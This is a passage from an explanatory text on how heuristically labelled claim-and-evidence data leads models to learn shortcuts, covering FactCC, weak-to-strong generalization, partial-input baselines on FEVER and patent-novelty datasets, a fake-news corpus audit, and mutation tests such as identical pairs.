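Clean examples that contradict the rules are especially useful in the second stage. Performance fell substantially when more than 70% of the clean labels matched the rules' labels. In the toy dataset the rules are right 90% of the time, so a random sample of 50 clean pairs would contain only about five pairs that contradict the rules, and in all of them the cited passage would not support the claim.

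### Where the two studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues reproduced the 2023 results and found crossover points below 200 on four of six older datasets. The two sides agree about these older benchmarks but disagree about which tasks are typical of real use.

Even there, the gap is smaller than the titles suggest. Ten clean examples per class is 770 examples for Banking77, not far below a crossover point of just over 1,000. Class imbalance explains the Claude9 result. More than 90% of that dataset belongs to one class, so 200 randomly chosen clean labels include fewer than 20 unfair clauses of all types combined.

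The studies also compare clean fine-tuning with different baselines. In the claim about ten examples per class, the baseline uses clean labels only for validation. For a crossover point, the baseline is the better of two models, one of which also trains on the clean labels, so the crossover point tends to be higher.

Both approaches take work that these counts don't include. Zhang and colleagues looked at 250 labelled examples while writing the rules for the Amazon dataset, in addition to the clean labels in the comparison. Zhu and colleagues argue that labelling a few hundred examples may be cheaper than finding an expert who can also program. Which is cheaper probably depends on the task. Neither study included claim and evidence pairs, which have only two or three classes but are hard to label with keywords.

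### FactCC, a dataset built by editing sentences

FactCC is a model that checks whether a sentence in a summary (the claim) agrees with the article being summarised (the evidence). In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained it on 1,003,355 pairs that a program made from news articles. The program picked sentences from the articles and labelled each one consistent with its article. It also edited some of the sentences.

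| Edit | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, by translating into another language and back | "handed out to local politicians" becomes "issued … to local politicians" | consistent |
| Negation | "was predicted" becomes "wasn't predicted" | inconsistent |
| Pronoun swap | "his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife" | inconsistent |
| Name swap, using another name from the article | "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux" | inconsistent |
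| Number swap, using another number from the article | 12.6 million dollars becomes 3.45 million | inconsistent |
| Noise: randomly repeating or deleting words | "was predicted" becomes "was was predicted" | unchanged |

The program recorded where each sentence came from and which words it had changed. Kryściński and colleagues used these records to train a second version, FactCCX, that also marks the supporting passage in the article and the suspect words in the claim. This extra supervision did not improve its verdicts. Its balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 72.9%, against 74.2% for FactCC. But people checked claims 21% faster with the highlights.

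The clean test set contained 503 sentences that real summarisation systems had written and the researchers had labelled. Models trained on human labels from FEVER and from MNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, scored only about 52% on it. This result doesn't fairly compare clean labels with heuristic ones, because the human labels belonged to different kinds of text. Kryściński and colleagues had also removed the neutral examples, in which the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim, from both datasets before training. FactCC's development also relied on clean data, because the team used 931 labelled summary sentences to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

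Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained several models on pairs made with FactCC's edits. The models' accuracy was above 90% on held-out pairs made by the same program, but between 72% and 77% on real summaries of the same kind of news article. During training, accuracy on the artificial pairs stayed constant while accuracy on real summaries fluctuated widely, so the artificial pairs were of little use for choosing a model.

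Goyal and Durrett repeated this with XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that combine information from across the article. The models trained on edited summaries scored between 51% and 54%, barely better than guessing. One of them, which classifies a whole sentence at once, rose from 50.9% to 65.6% when they trained it on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries instead. A model that could also learn from the annotators' marks on individual words reached 78.7%.

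Besides being correctly labelled, the clean training examples had the advantage of coming from the same set of summaries as the test examples. On the other kind of news article, the best model trained on human-labelled XSum summaries scored 55.9%, while the best model trained on edited sentences from that kind of article scored 76.7%. Rule-made examples therefore worked better than clean ones when their errors roughly matched those in the test set and the clean examples' errors did not.

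The failure on XSum has at least two possible causes, which the accuracy figures do not separate. The name and number swaps insert details from the article, whereas 60% of the errors Goyal and Durrett found in one system's XSum summaries involved adding information that is not in the article. The training labels were also probably often wrong, because the program treated XSum's reference summaries as consistent, and Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that 75% of them contain errors.

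*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) tested FactCC against human judgements of 2,250 summaries. After controlling for the dataset and the summarisation system, FactCC's scores correlated with the judgements at 0.36 on the kind of news it was trained on and at 0.07 on XSum. On XSum, the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was higher, at 0.25, so FactCC did not fail completely there. It missed almost all errors that link statements wrongly, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person in an earlier sentence. It also did worse on the errors of newer, pretrained summarisers, so a fixed set of edits that imitates summarisers' errors can become outdated as summarisers improve.

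### Labels written by language models

A language model can also act as the labeller. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when the model that learns from the labels is more capable than the one that wrote them. Their interest was in how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on true labels, let it label new examples and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the result. They also trained the larger model on true labels to get a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

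$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{labeller}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{labeller}} .$$

A value of 0 means the student is no more accurate than its labeller, and 1 means it is as accurate as a student trained on clean labels. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap across 22 language tasks, including judging whether one text follows from another. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and are now several generations old, so the exact percentages matter less than the conditions under which students surpassed or copied their labellers.

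Even successful students copied some of their labeller's mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with a labeller of 70% accuracy on 70% of examples, so higher agreement means that the two share errors. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the labeller's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to predict. As in the experiments with keyword rules, students could improve early in training and then gradually copy more of their labeller's errors. Stopping training at the best moment, which requires true labels to identify, recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks.

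Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error while holding its rate fixed, which comes close to a direct test of the earlier derivation. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features for science questions. The labeller could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the labeller's mistakes exactly. The student was little more accurate than the labeller. When the same number of labels were wrong because of random flips instead, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labeller's output, and the student roughly matched the labeller's accuracy before the flips, filtering out the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

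They also wrote the weak label into the question itself, as an opinion on whether the answer was correct, which gave the student an artefact that matched every training label. The recovered share of the gap fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers had raised this share to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but raised it to only 0.05 here, with large variation between tasks.

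Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a labeller that had itself learned from biased data. The data had a majority group in which a cue fits the label, such as cows in pastures, and a minority group in which it does not. In their theory, a student with enough labelled examples always improves on its labeller if the minority group is equally common in the labeller's training data and in the examples it labels. If the minority group's shares of the two datasets differ, the improvement tends to shrink as the square of the difference, and can vanish even with unlimited examples. Their experiments, which included image benchmarks, agreed with the theory. The proof covers only a simplified regression problem in which both models can represent the correct answer, and a student that beats its labeller may still rely on the cue.

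For claim and evidence pairs, these results suggest that a labeller's overall accuracy poorly predicts how useful its labels are. If a language model labels the pairs and misjudges difficult passages in ways that are hard to predict, a stronger student may learn not to repeat those errors. But if the labeller accepts any passage that shares a subject with the claim, the student can easily learn that rule.

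### Different causes of the same gap

A lower score on a clean test does not by itself show that a model trained on heuristic labels learned a shortcut. Suppose one model marks a toy pair "supported" whenever the claim and passage share a subject, while another judges support properly but makes random mistakes on 10% of the pairs of each kind.

| Model | Right on 400 cited, supporting | Right on 100 cited, not supporting | Right on 500 unrelated | Clean accuracy |
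|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only for a shared subject | 400 | 0 | 500 | 90% |
| Judges support, with random mistakes | 360 | 90 | 450 | 90% |

Both models score ten points below a perfect model. Scoring the three kinds of pair separately distinguishes them, but a tester has to suspect the problem already to choose that breakdown. The breakdown also doesn't identify the exact cue, because a model that relied on a shared name, shared words or a matching article title could produce the same first row. Identifying the cue takes tests that change one cue at a time.

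A model can also rely on a shortcut when there is no gap. The first model would score 100% on a clean test set that left out all 100 cited passages that fail to support their claims.

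## Audits that hide part of the input

A tester can run a partial-input baseline without suspecting any particular cue. For claim and evidence pairs, this usually means training a model on the claims alone. Since the label depends on both texts, the model should do little better than guessing.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

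1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

The tester then compares the score with chance, usually the accuracy of always giving the most common label, and with the score of a model that sees everything. If $c$ is the claim, the highest accuracy that any claim-only model can reach is

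$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\max_{y} P(\tilde y = y \mid c)\right],$$

because the best guess for each claim is the label it carries most often. A real model has limited data and may fall well short of this. A score clearly above chance therefore proves that the claims carry information about the labels, but a score at chance proves only that this particular model found none.

### From language inference to FEVER

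The method became well known in 2018 through research on natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The premise corresponds to the evidence and the hypothesis to the claim. SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs, uses image captions as premises. Crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each label.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes the habits these workers fell into. One worker contradicted a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she is not taking money for any of them. To write implied hypotheses, workers often just removed details such as gender or number. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs in the hypothesis got 67% of the labels right, about twice the rate of guessing.

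*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the idea more widely. Its hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019). The 2018 paper allows for the innocent explanation that a model may judge a hypothesis correctly from background knowledge about the world.

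*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) reports the same test on FEVER. A BERT classifier that saw only the claims reached 61.7% accuracy on three equally common labels, where chance is 33.3%. NSMN, the best model in the comparison that read the evidence, reached 69.7%, so the claim-only model achieved 78% of NSMN's gain over chance. The comparison somewhat favors the claim-only model, because BERT is the stronger architecture. When both models read the evidence on a two-label version of the task, BERT scored 86.2% and NSMN 81.8%.

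To find the cues, the researchers ranked pairs of adjacent words in the claims by a measure called local mutual information. For a phrase $w$ and a label $l$ it is

$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)} .$$

The first factor favours frequent phrases. Without it, a phrase that occurred only once would rank near the top because it could have only one label. The top phrase for "refuted" was "did not". About a fifth of all training claims are labelled "refuted", compared with 83% of those containing "did not". "Yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" follow the same pattern, because annotators often made a true claim false by negating it. FEVER's labels are clean, so this artefact comes entirely from how people wrote the claims.

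Background knowledge could also have helped BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia. To test this, the researchers trained an older claim-only classifier twice. It scored 57.3% with pretrained word representations and 54.1% with random ones, which contain no prior knowledge. Such knowledge therefore explains only a small part of the older model's success, although BERT may contain more of it. The paper also proposes reweighting the training claims to weaken the cues.

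### How patent records become labels

Judging patent novelty is a similar task, but its labels come from existing records. A patent claim is a single sentence that defines an invention as a combination of features. The invention lacks novelty if one earlier document discloses all of those features. That document serves as the evidence, and the answer depends on comparing it with the claim.

When someone applies for a European patent, an examiner looks for earlier documents and lists them in a search report. An "X" marks a document that discloses the whole invention, a "Y" one that makes it obvious, and an "A" one that gives technical background. The examiner also cites the relevant paragraphs. In *PatentMatch*, Risch, Alder and colleagues (2021) turned these reports into training data. They labelled a claim paired with a paragraph cited from an X document as positive, and a claim paired with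 a paragraph cited from an A document as negative. They left out Y documents because they considered them too close to X documents. This produced 6,259,703 pairs from 31,238 applications.

The examiners judged whole documents, but the rule gives every cited paragraph its document's label. In *Comparing Complex Concepts with Transformers*, Blume, Heidari and Hewel (2024) point out that a single paragraph rarely covers every feature of a claim. Examiners may also cite a long range of paragraphs for convenience when only some of them matter. An examiner can also withdraw the X itself after the applicant replies.

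Blume and colleagues also found cues unrelated to novelty. Of the A citations, 30% refer to less than 3,000 characters of text, compared with 19% of the X citations. On an equal mix of the two, a rule that labelled every short citation "A" and the rest "X" would be right 55.5% of the time using length alone. A citations are also slightly more likely to refer to European applications (27% against 24%).

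Risch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two balanced versions of their data and reached only 54% and 52% accuracy. Both versions give each claim as many positive examples as negative ones, so the claims alone contain no cue to the label and, by the formula above, no claim-only model can exceed 50%. BERT therefore learned very little from the pairs. That could be because the comparison is hard, many paragraph labels are wrong, or both.

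Blume and colleagues worked with longer passages and trained a small model to score the X passage above the A passage for a given claim. To stop it from learning what X passages look like in general, they added examples in which the A passage was a better match than an X passage cited against a different claim. The model picked the X document over the A document 63.05% of the time. It was right 99.61% of the time against a random document, presumably because a random document is usually about something else.

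### FiNE-Patents and the claim-only model

In *Is It Novel and Why?*, Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026) built the FiNE-Patents dataset from changes to patent claims during examination. An applicant files a claim, and the examiner writes an opinion identifying the passages of an earlier document that disclose each feature. The applicant then usually narrows the claim, and the office grants the new version. Under the labelling rule, the filed claim is "not novel" over that document and the granted claim is "novel". The opinions are more precise than search reports. Only 19% of the passages cited in the search reports also appear in the opinions, partly because the reports merge citations for several claims. Examiners can still be wrong, and Knappich and colleagues say the reliability of the opinions needs more study.

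This rule takes the two classes of claim from different stages of drafting, so they also differ in length. Granted claims are longer because narrowing a claim usually means adding conditions. Knappich and colleagues sorted the claims into 100 bins by length and discarded claims from the larger class in each bin until the classes were equal. This left 3,658 of about 8,800 claims. They also removed reference numerals, the bracketed numbers that link a part of the invention to a drawing, as in "a device (10)". Granted claims had contained 12.1 of these on average, and filed claims 0.3.

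They then fine-tuned BERT on 1,454 claims without showing it the earlier documents. On 1,844 test claims, about half of them novel, it was right 75.2% of the time.

A score like this does not reveal what the cue is, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such tests, points out. Knappich and colleagues therefore trained a logistic regression model, whose weights are easy to inspect, on simple features of the claims. It reached 66.3%. Its most important features included:

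- phrases that narrow a claim, such as "wherein", "characterized" and "in that the";
- technical fields in which one label was more common;
- the number of features in the claim;
- counts of punctuation marks.

BERT may not use the same features. The two models' predictions agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.45 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Some of these cues have a real connection to novelty. A narrower claim is more likely to be novel, and "wherein" often introduces a narrowing condition. But the claim alone isn't enough to determine whether a particular earlier document discloses it.

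### Prompted models on the claims that BERT got wrong

Knappich and colleagues next tested whether language models that had not been trained on these labels relied on the same cues. They used adversarial filtering, which removes the examples that a chosen model gets right. The claim-only BERT had misclassified about 457 test claims, and 278 remained after they balanced the two classes. BERT therefore scores zero on this subset, and a model that relies on the same cues should do badly too.

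The prompted models all belong to Qwen, a family of open-weight models.

| Model | Reads the earlier document | Accuracy on all test claims | Accuracy on the 278 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | no | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Logistic regression | no | 66.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking mode | no | 53.7% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking mode | yes | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | yes | 65.1% | 62.8% |
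| Qwen3.5-397B | yes | 69.1% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, several answers combined | yes | 70.7% | 67.5% |

The model that never sees the earlier document scored highest on the full test set. On the filtered claims, logistic regression fell well below chance, while the prompted models' scores changed by at most four points. With 278 claims, the sampling error for a model scoring 65% is nearly six points either way, so these results rule out heavy reliance on BERT's cues by the prompted models, but not slight reliance. Qwen3-30B also dropped close to chance without the earlier document, which suggests that it relied mostly on that document.

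The prompted models' advantage may be due more to training than to ability. They had not been shown which phrases go with which label in this dataset, whereas BERT had learned from 1,454 examples. Fine-tuning one of the Qwen models on the same labels would have tested this, but Knappich and colleagues did not report doing so.

### The check on PANORAMA

Knappich and colleagues repeated the claim-only test on PANORAMA, a dataset that Lim, Nam and colleagues (2025) built from 8,143 US patent applications. One of its tasks is to predict whether an examiner rejected a claim as not novel, rejected it as obvious or allowed it. A language model extracted these labels from the examiners' letters. Seven patent professionals checked 1,874 claims and found errors in 141, nearly all in the legal ground for rejection. The letters are often ambiguous, and the reviewers disagreed on about a third of the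 claims.

A classifier that used only the claim's wording and structure reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of 41%, compared with about 32% for random answers. Of the 12 prompted models that Lim and colleagues had tested with the earlier documents, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better, scoring 45.4% when it reasoned step by step. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current ones could do.

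The claim-only result also makes it harder to interpret the gains from fine-tuning on PANORAMA, which raised three small models' scores from 15–29% to 48–52%. The models may have learned to compare claims with earlier documents, but much of the gain could have come from learning cues in the claims. Fine-tuning the same models on claims alone would help to separate these explanations.

### A fake-news corpus with near-perfect scores

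The news corpus that Verma audited in September 2026 is an extreme case because it contains no evidence to hide. Judging whether an article is true generally takes information from outside it, so the near-perfect scores on this corpus must come largely from something other than checking facts. Removing the obvious artefacts had barely lowered the score of a simple word-based model, so Verma ran several more probes to see what was left.

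| Change to the cleaned corpus | F1 of the word-based model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9814 |
| Only the titles | 0.9265 |
| Only 543 training articles (2%) | 0.9334 |
| Only 135 training articles | 0.6802 |
| The 100 most telling words deleted | 0.9600 |
| The 1,000 most telling words deleted | 0.9263 |

The results suggest that the difference in house style appears throughout the text. "Said" and the names of weekdays were associated with real articles, while "video", "featured image" and "Getty" were associated with fake ones. Deleting a thousand words lowered the score by less than six points, so deleting words cannot remove such a difference. The result with 543 articles is informative mainly because the model started with no knowledge of language. A pretrained model might learn a hard task from as few examples.

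Separately, without cleaning, 19.37% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set, so a model could get them right from memory. That figure is a lower bound because the audit looked only for exact copies.

A stronger model did not avoid the shortcut. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the same articles. On an ordinary test set, its F1 was 0.9993, against 0.9905 for the best word-based model. On topics absent from training, with the original mix of real and fake articles restored, its F1 fell to 0.6886, while the word-based model scored 0.9427. The word-based model also ranked articles on the new topics better than DistilBERT in each of five training runs. Verma tested only one pretrained model, with standard settings. The articles on new topics also came from different sections and sources, so topic may not be the only reason for the drop.

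Two common safeguards did not reveal the problem. DistilBERT scored an F1 of 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics just before it failed on the new topics. Scores were also nearly unchanged when the test articles were later than the training articles, because the publishers' style had not changed.

### Whether the full model uses the cue

A partial-input baseline is a different model from the one a developer intends to use. It can therefore reveal a cue in the dataset but not whether a full-input model relies on that cue, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. Giving the finished model half an input is not conclusive either, because the model may behave oddly on inputs unlike any it trained on. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues instead replaced part of the input with text from another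 example, and found that reliance on partial input varied mainly with the dataset.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore context by editing examples by hand. They took examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, kept the part that gave the label away, and rewrote the rest so that the correct label changed. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, which describes a girl walking an ox in a lush green field. The new premise puts her on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

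RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, usually changed its answer, which a model that relied only on the hypothesis would not have done. Its accuracy was between 75% and 90% on seven of the eight kinds of edit, which together covered 600 examples, but only 42% on edits that changed the label from "neither" to "implied". The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, but the model clearly used the premise in most cases, even though it had trained on data in which the hypothesis alone often predicts the label.

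Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found cases of both kinds in one dataset. The task is to read the log of an AI agent's run and identify the step that made the run fail. The dataset's builders inserted an error at one step to create examples with known answers. In 310 of the 311 runs from one agent system, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error, an unintended result of how the builders resumed the run, so the rule "choose the last step that contains reasoning" was right 99.7% of the time.

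Prompted models scored between 56% and 59% on these runs, and models fine-tuned on the labels scored at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning. The error stayed where it was, so the correct answer did not change.

| Model | Points lost after the change |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 4.5 |
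| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 30.9 and 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 97.7 and 99.0 |

A classifier that could not see where the reasoning stopped lost 9.0 points, so the added text itself probably accounts for no more than that. The comparison between the two versions of Qwen3-8B is especially useful because they differ only in fine-tuning. It supports the idea that the prompted models did well on the filtered patent claims at least partly because they had never trained on the labels.

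### What a low score can miss

A partial-input baseline cannot detect a cue that depends on both parts of the input. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this on SNLI by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, with each combination standing for one label.

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | implied | neither | contradicted |
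| C | contradicted | implied | neither |
| E | neither | contradicted | implied |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. A model given both can determine the label without using the meaning of either sentence.

The toy dataset has the same weakness without any code words. Suppose it pairs each of 500 claims once with its cited passage and once with a passage cited for an unrelated claim. Every claim has the heuristic label "supported" once and "not supported" once, and so does every passage. A claim-only model and a passage-only model could do no better than 50%, but whether the claim and passage share a subject would still predict all 1,000 heuristic labels.

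PANORAMA may contain a cue of this kind. For a rejected claim, the input includes the paragraph that the examiner cited against it. An allowed claim has no such paragraph, so Lim and colleagues inserted one that the examiner had cited against another claim in the same application. A poor match between claim and paragraph could therefore indicate "allowed", and a model given only the claim could not use that cue.

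Feng and colleagues also looked for such cues in the original SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT reached 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With the extra word, the model solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had missed. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the only word from the premise was "camera", and the model correctly answered "contradicted". The most similar training examples paired crying children with premises about children smiling at a camera. A person might make the same guess, but it would still be based on almost no information about the picture.

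### What filtering against one model can test

Filtering is also a way to build whole datasets. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, a method that removes examples whose labels are predictable from artefacts. Earlier adversarial filtering retrained a model in every round, which takes a lot of compute with a model the size of BERT. The WinoGrande team instead fine-tuned RoBERTa once, on 6,000 of their 53,000 examples, then discarded those and used the model to turn the other 47,000 into numerical summaries for the filter to work on. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite can remove examples with artefacts that nobody had identified beforehand, which is an advantage over methods that target known cues.

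A filter can only catch artefacts that its own models can detect. The wrong answers in SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, were selected to fool a group of simple classifiers, some of which received only part of the input. Feng and colleagues note that BERT, a much stronger model that received the full input, then solved the dataset easily. They suggest that SWAG may still have contained artefacts too subtle for the filter.

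The 278 patent claims have the same limitation, because they test only for the cues that the claim-only BERT uses. A model that relied on another cue, such as how many words the claim shares with the earlier document, could score as well on these claims as on the full test set.

Even a model that uses no shortcut can score lower on a filtered set, because filtering raises the proportion of wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the patent labels were wrong at random. BERT agreed with 75.2% of the labels, so it would have matched the true answer about 78% of the time. On a wrongly labelled claim, matching the true answer counts as a mistake, so filtering would keep about 78% of those claims but only 22% of the others. About 16% of the filtered claims would then have wrong labels, and a perfect model would drop from 95% on the full test set to 84% on the filtered one.

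Testing a model on the examples that a cue gets wrong is still useful, especially when overall scores are equal. On a dataset of 163 failed agent runs, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1, which read each run from the start, with a classifier that saw only the words of one turn at a time. Each was right on 82 runs, but only 36 runs were common to both. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 runs that the classifier missed, so it was not simply using the same cues.

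The type of failure explained much of the difference. Where the dataset's builders had inserted an error, the classifier was right 65.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 48.1%. On naturally occurring failures, the classifier was right 20.0% of the time and GPT-4.1 54.5%. Inserted errors may leave traces in the wording that natural ones do not, but the two groups also differed in subject. All the coding failures had inserted errors, and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of task.

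## Mutation tests on claim and evidence pairs, including identical pairs

A filtered test set keeps the labels that came with the data, including the wrong ones. Some mutation tests, such as the identical-pair test, avoid this problem because the change alone determines the correct label.

### Seven changes to one claim

The table starts from the toy claim about the Arlen bridge and the passage that supports it.

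| Mutation | Claim | Evidence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The Arlen bridge opened in 1931. | Traffic first crossed the Arlen bridge in May 1931. | supported |
| Identical pair | The Arlen bridge opened in 1931. | The Arlen bridge opened in 1931. | supported |
| Identical pair with one negation | The Arlen bridge opened in 1931. | The Arlen bridge did not open in 1931. | not supported |
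| Changed number | The Arlen bridge opened in 1951. | Traffic first crossed the Arlen bridge in May 1931. | not supported |
| Changed name | The Corvale bridge opened in 1931. | Traffic first crossed the Arlen bridge in May 1931. | not supported |
| Swapped order | Traffic first crossed the Arlen bridge in May 1931. | The Arlen bridge opened in 1931. | not supported |
| Empty evidence | The Arlen bridge opened in 1931. | (nothing) | not supported |
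| Harmless rewording | In 1931 the Arlen bridge opened. | Traffic first crossed the Arlen bridge in May 1931. | supported |

The swapped pair is labelled "not supported" because the new evidence gives no month. In a three-label scheme, the negated copy and the changed year would be "refuted", and the changed name, the swapped order and the empty evidence would be "not enough information".

Since the original pair is supported, the answer must stay the same for the identical pair and the harmless rewording, and change for the other five mutations. A tester needs both kinds of mutation, because a model that never changes its answer passes every test where the answer should stay the same, and a model that switches to "not supported" after any edit passes every test where it should change.

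Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, reviewed published metamorphic tests for language and found that most require the output to stay the same when a tester adds typos, substitutes synonyms or inserts irrelevant text. A claim-only model would pass any such test of the evidence, because its output doesn't depend on the evidence.

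The changed-year test also requires the tester to know the true label of the original pair, which heuristic labelling can get wrong. The identical pair, the negated copy and the empty evidence have a known answer without it. Suppose a tester changes a number in each of the 500 toy claims that the rules label "supported" and counts how often the model's answer changes. In 100 of those pairs the passage never supported the claim, so a model that correctly answers "not supported" before and after the change would appear to have missed it.

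A tester can run a rewording test without the true label by checking only that the two answers match, but matching answers can both be wrong. Manino and colleagues added the same neutral sentence to both reviews in pairs of film reviews and checked whether a sentiment model still ranked them in the same order. The model kept the expected order in every pair that included a review calling a film a "wretched work", although it had classified that review as positive.

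### Three shortcut models on the toy dataset

Three simple models illustrate what the identical pair and its negated copy can detect:

- **Claim only.** This model answers "supported" whenever the claim contains a year. Suppose 280 of the 400 supported claims contain one, along with 70 of the 100 claims whose cited passage fails to support them and 100 of the 500 claims with unrelated passages.
- **Subject matching.** This model answers "supported" whenever the claim and the passage share a subject.
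- **Word overlap.** This model answers "supported" when at least 60% of the claim's words occur in the passage.

Five of the bridge claim's six words occur in the passage about May 1931, three in the passage about the two lanes and none in the passage about owls, so the word-overlap model labels all three pairs correctly. Suppose word overlap also gives the correct labels for the other claims in the dataset.

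| Model | True labels matched | Identical pairs right | Negated copies right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 710 | 450 | 550 |
| Subject matching | 900 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Word overlap | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The claim-only model gives a claim the same answer whatever the evidence. It answers "supported" for 450 claims, which is right when the evidence is a copy of the claim and wrong when it is a negated copy. For the other 550, it is wrong on the copy and right on the negated copy. Any model that ignores the evidence will get a total of 1,000 answers right across the two tests, so it can't do well on both. If a claim counts only when the model gets both versions right, all three models score zero.

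The word-overlap model matches every true label in this dataset, so even a clean test set of the same kind would not reveal its weakness. The negated copy reveals it, because "The Arlen bridge did not open in 1931" still contains five of the claim's six words. Changing the year or the name in the claim also causes this model to fail, since four of the six words still match the original passage. The subject-matching model detects the changed name but not the changed year. Both models pass the empty-evidence test.

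It matters which text contains the negation, because a claim-only model trained on FEVER can learn to associate "did not" with "refuted". If the tester put the negation in the claim, such a model would give the right answer without using the evidence.

### Interpreting a failure or a pass

Failing an identical pair is always a mistake, because every statement supports itself. The failure shows that the model does not reliably judge whether the evidence supports the claim, but it does not identify the cause. The model may ignore the evidence. It may also handle identical texts badly because it never saw any in training, or reject a claim it has learned is false even though the evidence asserts it. A prompted language model may misinterpret the question when the two sentences are identical.

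A model that relies on the claim alone gives the same answer to the original pair, the identical pair and the negated copy. If the answer changes when only the evidence has changed, the model must be using the evidence, though perhaps only to check the subject.

Passing the identical-pair test proves much less than failing it, because many rules give the right answer. A model would pass if it only compared the texts' subjects, words or lengths, or if it answered "supported" to every pair.

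### Patent claims as a worked inference

The test also applies to patents. A document that repeats a claim word for word discloses every feature of it, so the correct answer for an identical pair is "not novel". The answer is the same under the American rule behind the labels in *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (2025), by which a claim is not novel if a single earlier document describes every element, expressly or inherently.

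Knappich and colleagues did not include this test in the FiNE-Patents study, but the result for their claim-only BERT follows from how it works. This model had the highest accuracy on the original labels, yet it classified 39.7% of the test claims as novel without using the earlier document. Replacing that document with a copy of the claim would leave the model's input unchanged, so it would still classify 39.7% of the claims as novel, and all of those predictions would be wrong.

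Patent law also requires the earlier document to explain the invention well enough for a specialist to carry it out, which a bare copy of a claim might not do. The dataset's definition of novelty omits this requirement.

In the same study, Qwen3-30B without its thinking mode would probably pass a test on identical pairs only because it rarely answers "novel". It called just 3.2% of the claims novel, and its accuracy was 52.0%. If it answered "not novel" as often on identical pairs, it would pass about 97% of them while doing little better than guessing on the real task. A tester should therefore compare the pass rate with how often the model gives the same answer to ordinary inputs.

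### Identical pairs in language inference

Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, ran the identical-pair test on three neural networks they had trained on the human-labelled SNLI dataset. They paired each of 1,098,734 sentences from the dataset's training set with itself. They also checked whether a model that judged two sentences contradictory still did so after they swapped the sentences.

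| Model | Accuracy on the SNLI test set | Identical pairs failed | Contradictions lost after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 80.99% | 23.76% | 46.17% |
| DAM | 86.29% | 0.09% | 16.70% |
| ESIM | 87.25% | 1.00% | 9.84% |

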